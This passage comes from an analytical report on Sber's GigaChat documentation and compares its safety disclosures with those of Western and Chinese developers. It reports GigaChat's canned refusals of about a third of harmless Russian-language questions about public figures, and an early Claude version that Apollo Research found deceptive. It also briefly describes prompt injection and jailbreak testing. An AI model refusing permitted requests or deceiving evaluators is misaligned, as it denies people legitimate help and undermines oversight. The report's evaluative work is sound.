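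The statement also warns that text from the Russian and English internet may have given the models stereotypes and biases, and calls thorough evaluations "crucial" for finding such weaknesses. The report contains no evaluation of bias. The limitations section covers reasoning ability, wordy answers, the tokenizer and reproducibility, and doesn't mention misuse.

### Traces of the filter in a hate-speech test

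MERA has a test that bears on bias, and the team ran it before writing the report. In ruHateSpeech, the model reads a remark, two replies and the name of a group, and must identify the reply that is toxic towards that group. According to MERA's *ruHateSpeech*, the organisers collected remarks from public chats, generated harmless replies by machine and had annotators check the combinations. People answer 98.5% of the 265 items correctly. GigaChat 2 MAX scores 64.5%, compared with 77.7% for the small open model, which is weaker at almost everything else.

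MERA gives a percentage for each target group. The percentages fit the following counts, which also reproduce the totals.

| Target of the toxic reply | Items | Open GigaChat-20B-A3B | GigaChat 2 MAX | GigaChat 3.1 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 108 | 88 | 92 | 98 |
| Men | 35 | 22 | 22 | 25 |
| LGBT people | 17 | 11 | 0 | 16 |
| Nationalities | 37 | 28 | 6 | 33 |
| Migrants | 7 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
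| Others | 61 | 52 | 49 | 55 |
| All | 265 | 206 | 171 | 233 |

GigaChat 2 MAX and GigaChat 2 Pro each got all 17 items about LGBT people wrong. A model that guessed would do this about once in 130,000 attempts, so ignorance can't explain it. More likely, the models' replies contained no answer, which counts as a mistake. The instructions for the run told GigaChat 2 MAX to output only the answer and not to apologise, so a refusal by the model itself is less likely. A filter that reacts to certain subjects and sends back a fixed message would produce this pattern. The pattern didn't appear with the open model, whose weights anyone can run without Sber's filter, or with GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, a later model with open weights, in MERA's entry of March 2026.

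This is an inference, as the leaderboard does not explain the zeros. If it is right, the filter hardly interfered with the harmlessness questions in ruHHH, where GigaChat 2 MAX got 55 of 58 right, but it blocked questions about whether a remark insults gay people or foreigners. The score of 64.5% would then be a poor measure of the model's ability to recognise hate speech.

### What outsiders found

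The best independent evidence on GigaChat's refusals comes from *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a Ghent University study by Noels, Bied and colleagues. They asked 14 models from the West, China and Russia to "tell me about" 2,371 politicians, activists, diplomats and soldiers, in up to six languages depending on what each model supported. They tested GigaChat Max Preview 1.0.26.20, a predecessor of the GigaChat 2 models, in Russian and English.

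GigaChat refused 33.5% of the requests in Russian, the highest rate for any model in any language, and 7.5% of those in English. YandexGPT, the other Russian model, refused 27.0% in Russian. No Western or Chinese model tested in Russian refused more than 3.4%. GigaChat's rate also varied with the person's birthplace, from 38.1% for people born in Russia to 28.8% for those born in Africa and about 16% for those born in the United States or China.

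The researchers classified a refusal as "canned" if a model gave the same reply to many different questions, a sign that a rule outside the model had replaced its answer. Nearly all of GigaChat's refusals were canned. It refused 33.5% of the questions in Russian, 33.2% with canned text, and all of its refusals in English were canned. This fits well with the "censorship filter" in the GigaChat report. A filter that blocks a third of simple questions about public figures is hard to reconcile with the statement's concern for the right to access information.

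When GigaChat did answer, it was not unusually evasive. Noels and colleagues also checked whether each model left out accusations of crimes that at least 80% of the models mentioned. In English, GigaChat omitted such an accusation for 4 of 47 Russian-born figures, while GPT-4o did so for 11. These numbers are small and exclude everyone GigaChat refused to discuss. The researchers also caution that grouping figures by birthplace combines officials with their opponents, so the refusal rates do not show whom the filter protects.

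A news report from August 2025 suggests that Sber also adjusts political answers after release. A pro-war blogger, Ivan Dymov, asked GigaChat for "objective, independent" Russian-language media, and it recommended several outlets that the authorities had labelled "foreign agents". After journalists noticed, the developers appear to have changed the answer, and the chatbot then recommended only state-controlled media, according to Meduza (2025). Meduza was among the outlets first recommended, so it has a stake in the story. But the episode illustrates why test results for any hosted chatbot may not last, since the operator can change its answers the next day.

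Downloaded weights stay the same, and a later open model was less restricted in a small test. In *Iva's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Iva put 21 politically sensitive questions, such as who started the war in Ukraine, to a preview of GigaChat 3. Iva ran the model outside Sber's service, and so without its filter. It refused two questions in English. In Russian it refused three and gave three answers with a pro-Russian slant. The Chinese model Qwen was asked 21 questions that are sensitive in China and gave slanted answers to 19 of them in each language. Anthropic's Claude wrote the questions and analysed the answers. A sample of 21 is too small for exact comparisons.

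## How does the report compare with Western, Chinese and later Sber documents?

Around the same time, some developers published the safety tests missing from *GigaChat Family*, while others also left them out. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (March 2025) covers open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, a range that includes GigaChat-A3B's size. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) covers closed models. A system card is a developer's account of a model's risks, safety tests and safeguards, while a technical report mainly explains how the developer built the model.

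Two Chinese reports, Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (May 2025) and DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024), describe models with downloadable weights. DeepSeek also released a paper on its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. A longer, peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* that September, three months after Sber's report.

In the table, "disclosed" means a document gives specific methods or results, and "partial" means it gives only a general description or leaves out something important. GigaChat has two columns because the team treated its open and closed models so differently.

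| | GigaChat-A3B (open) | GigaChat 2 (closed) | Gemma 3 | Claude 4 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek V3 | R1 in Nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | disclosed | absent | disclosed | absent | disclosed | disclosed | disclosed |
| Data size and sources | disclosed | absent | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Compute | partial | absent | partial | absent | partial | disclosed | disclosed |
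| Post-training method | partial | absent | partial | partial | disclosed | disclosed | disclosed |
| Harmful-request tests | absent | absent | partial | disclosed | absent | absent | disclosed |
| Red-teaming | absent | absent | partial | disclosed | absent | absent | partial |
| Dangerous-capability tests | absent | absent | partial | disclosed | absent | absent | absent |
| Outside safety testing | absent | absent | absent | partial | absent | absent | absent |

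### Where GigaChat discloses more, and less

The GigaChat Family Technical Report compares best on training data, which it breaks down by source for the open models. Alibaba reports 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, and DeepSeek reports 14.8 trillion for V3, but neither breaks its total down by source. Anthropic lists the kinds of material it used, including public web pages, data from contractors and synthetic text, but gives no total.

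The GigaChat report discloses much less about compute than the DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma 3 reports. DeepSeek reports that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which is enough to estimate the cost. Google gives the type and number of chips used for each Gemma 3 model, but not how long they ran. Sber gives only a carbon dioxide figure, which outsiders can't convert into chip-hours or a number of chips.

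The differences are larger on safety. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with requests that broke the company's rules and found that more than 98% of the responses were harmless. It also tested harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and the model refused fewer than 1% of them. Reporting both rates matters because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first test. The Ghent study of political figures suggests that Sber's hosted service had a serious problem with refusing harmless requests.

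Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 4 with and without extra safeguards against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document for an AI agent to follow. The model resisted 71% of attacks without the safeguards and 89% with them. Similar figures for Sber's "censorship filter" would have shown how much protection it adds.

To test Claude Opus 4 for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out a serious risk and released the model with stricter protections. It also published the findings of an outside tester, Apollo Research, which found so much deception in an early version that it recommended against releasing that version.

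Google's safety chapter for Gemma 3 takes up about a page. Human raters judged the models' answers to machine-written hostile requests, and multiple-choice questions tested the models' knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Google reports few violations and little knowledge of these hazards but gives no scores to support either claim.

DeepSeek's V3 report has the same gap as GigaChat's. Its closest thing to a safety result is V3's score of 87% on the safety part of RewardBench, a test in which the model picks the better of two answers, sometimes to dangerous requests. Like ruHHH, RewardBench measures how well a model judges answers that others wrote.

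### Is the divide between West and China?

A common generalisation is that closed Western developers write a lot about risk and little about training, while Chinese developers of open models do the reverse. The Claude 4 card and the two Chinese technical reports fit this well. The Gemma 3 report fits less well, because Google is a Western company that released the model's weights, and the report covers both subjects in moderate detail. This suggests that the divide is partly between closed and open models, since users need to know the architecture of a model they run themselves.

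The Nature version of the R1 paper is a clear exception. DeepSeek had already published its training method, and it added a long safety assessment after referees asked for more information. It wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English, ran several public safety tests, and tried more than 2,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek rated R1's safety without its external risk-control system as moderate, about equal to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and reported better results with the system on. It also warned that open models are more exposed to jailbreaks when people run them without such a system, which applies to anyone who downloads GigaChat-A3B.

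The documentation for GigaChat's open models resembles that for Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3, with a fairly full account of training and almost nothing on risk. For GigaChat 2 MAX, its 2025 flagship, Sber published neither the model's size nor how it responds to dangerous requests. Alibaba disclosed Qwen3's size, and Anthropic showed how Claude Opus 4 responds to dangerous requests but kept its size secret.

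### Should a short paper on a small model have a safety section?

The best defence of the GigaChat team is that a frontier system card is the wrong standard, because the report is a short demonstration paper and the models it describes in detail are small. Gemma 3's results support the point about size. If Google's larger open models showed little knowledge of weapons, GigaChat-A3B would probably have shown little in a trial like Anthropic's.

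But the paper also promotes GigaChat 2 MAX, a much stronger model that the public could already use. The paper compares its capabilities with those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so it is reasonable to compare their safety documentation too.

Lack of space does not explain the omission either. The paper has a table that gives eight scores each for more than 20 models, and a refusal rate would have needed one more column. The paper also includes an appendix on steering the model towards sport. The team could have translated an existing public set of harmful requests, such as the 939 prompts in Do-Not-Answer, as MERA's organisers did for ruHHH.

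The GigaChat team knew of at least one detailed safety disclosure, since their report credits Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) for the method it uses to generate training examples from rare documents. Meta's paper compares how often its models break safety rules with how often they wrongly refuse requests, and describes a trial in which 62 volunteers attempted cyberattacks with and without Llama's help. A 14-page paper couldn't be expected to match that, but it could have made a start by giving those two rates and a sentence on how they were measured.

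### The pattern in 2026

The divide was still visible in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which again has chapters on harmful requests, deception and dangerous capabilities but gives no parameter count. Anthropic also reports that the model scored so high on the company's existing cybersecurity tests that they no longer showed the limits of its abilities.

The Chinese company Z.ai published its GLM-5 technical report in the same month. It gives the model's size (744 billion parameters, 40 billion active) and the amount of training data (28.5 trillion tokens), and describes the training in detail, but has no safety chapter, so DeepSeek's Nature paper had not made safety disclosure the norm in Chinese technical reports.

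### Sber's later models

Sber's later releases are a good test of the small-model defence because they are neither small nor described only in conference papers. They are also far more open. *Sber unveils open-source AI suite for Russian language & media* (Hipolito, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Sber released the weights of GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview, together with speech, image and video models. The flagship had previously been closed, so outsiders could now run and test Sber's largest model themselves. *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning* (salute-developers) again stresses that the team used no foreign base weights.

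| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Real software bugs fixed (SWE-bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview | November 2025 | 702 billion | 36 billion | – |
| GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | March 2026 | 702 billion | 36 billion | 8.6% |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | July 2026 | 432 billion | 28 billion | 42.6% |
| GigaChat 4 | November 2026 | 708 billion | 41 billion | 80.9% |

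Sber released the preview before giving it a full round of preference training, and added that stage for version 3.1, according to the GigaChat 3.1 Ultra model card published with the weights. The team generated the preference pairs from the preview's own answers so that training would address its actual mistakes. The card lists endless repetition among these mistakes and reports better formatting, citations and tool use. The average score in four arena comparisons rose from 43.6 to 81.6. The card mentions no preference data on harmful requests.

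This card contains more about preference training than the 2025 report, but no safety evaluation. It lists 12 tests of knowledge, mathematics and code besides the arenas. The team did run ruHHH again, and MERA lists 155 of 178 answers as correct, two more than for GigaChat 2 MAX. The ruEthics scores also rose slightly, to between 0.348 and 0.514. Sber left both results off the card, which gives only the overall MERA score.

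The MERA entry also reveals the template that turns a conversation into text for the model. The template begins with a standing message from Sber, which has the highest priority and sets conditions for the whole conversation, such as the safety policy and the rules of dialogue. Instructions from the app's developer come next, then the user's requests, and then the descriptions and results of outside tools. If the model follows this order, it should put the user's request above an instruction hidden in a web page. This is a sensible defence against prompt injection, but the entry includes no test of whether it works.

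Sber's message also tells GigaChat, in one sentence, to answer "safely, in accordance with the current legislation of the Russian Federation", while trying to help the user. The template doesn't define "safely". Russian law is a demanding standard for political subjects, since it punishes "discrediting" the army and treats what it calls the international LGBT movement as extremist. A model that followed the sentence strictly would have to refuse some requests that are harmless elsewhere. Sber calls the rules in its message irrevocable, but anyone who runs the weights can delete them from the template.

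GigaChat 3.5 Ultra followed in July 2026, free in the assistant and as open source (Mitchell, 2026, *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI*). Sber also released the base model and checkpoints, copies saved during training, which let researchers study how the model's behaviour develops. The "Alignment" section of the GigaChat 3.5 Ultra model card is only two sentences long. It lists the training stages and credits a new one, online reinforcement learning, with gains in following instructions and in the arenas. In online reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training program makes highly rated answers more likely. The card doesn't explain what the scoring system rewarded. It gives about 35 benchmark results for the base and chat models, none of them on safety. This card and the one for 3.1 refer readers to articles on the Russian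 technology site Habr for details.

### GigaChat 4 can act, not only answer

Sber presented GigaChat 4 on 26 November 2026 at AI Journey, its annual conference. The model can work in the background for several hours, planning a task, acting, checking the result and correcting its mistakes, according to CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026). It runs inside a "harness", software that gives it access to code, files, search, outside services and other models. In one Sber demonstration, it wrote a multiplayer simulation of an operating system and put it on a server after a single prompt, according to *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), a press release on ITWeb.

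The training disclosures remain good. Antipov (2026), in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*, reports that planned pre-training rose from about 11 to 20 trillion tokens. Each MoE layer uses 8 of 256 routed experts and one shared expert. Sber again published the base model, intermediate checkpoints and a technical report.

The size of GigaChat 4's improvement over GigaChat 3.5 Ultra depends on which earlier score one uses. Antipov gives 3.5 Ultra 64.7% on SWE-bench Verified, citing the new technical report, while the July model card has 42.6%. On Terminal-Bench 2, which tests command-line work, the two figures are 30.3% and 13.5%. The most likely explanation is that the higher scores belong to a separate reasoning version, since Faisal (2026), in *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4*, notes that version 3.5 used different models for quick and reasoned answers.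 GigaChat 4 scores 71.3% on Terminal-Bench 2, a large gain from either earlier score.

Neither the press release nor Faisal's summary of the launch mentions any safety result. This is weak evidence about the technical report, because journalists covering a launch tend to pick out size and benchmark scores. But Sber did promote the model for hours of unsupervised work without publicising how often it obeys hidden instructions or exceeds its permissions, and a test like ruHHH would reveal little about either.

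Outsiders could do this testing, but it would be expensive. The compressed version of GigaChat 4 needs 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Faisal also points out that Sber is under US blocking sanctions, which may discourage American researchers. When he wrote, two days after the launch, no independent evaluator had tested the model. A smaller version with 37 billion parameters runs on one H100, but its licence allows only non-commercial use by individuals. The much more capable flagship has the permissive MIT licence, so the restriction on the smaller model evidently serves a commercial purpose rather than a safety one.

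### What Sber has promised as a company

In 2021, Sber adopted AI ethics principles on controllability, transparency, reliability, responsible use and freedom from bias. It also signed Russia's voluntary AI ethics code that October. Both cover AI in general, so they presumably apply to GigaChat. Neither sets a level of risk at which Sber must withhold a model or commits Sber to publishing safety tests for each release.

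The manifesto that accompanied GigaChat 4 is more specific but has a narrower subject. It comes from the Council on Generative Software Development, an industry body chaired by Kirill Menshov, a senior vice-president of Sberbank. Menshov and Russia's digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, were among the first to sign it. According to ITWeb, the manifesto leaves responsibility for an AI agent's work with a person, who sets the goal, grants permissions, accepts the result and can stop the agent. Companies that join must also follow principles on the origin of changes, agents' authority, verification and security, and measurable results. These rules are useful for companies that use coding agents, but they don't oblige Sber to test a model before releasing it.

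Anthropic's policy, by contrast, links test results to required safeguards, and the biological weapons trial was part of that process. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish broadly similar frameworks with thresholds for unacceptable risk. They included Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai, but not Sber. Although Zhipu signed, its GLM-5 report has no safety chapter.
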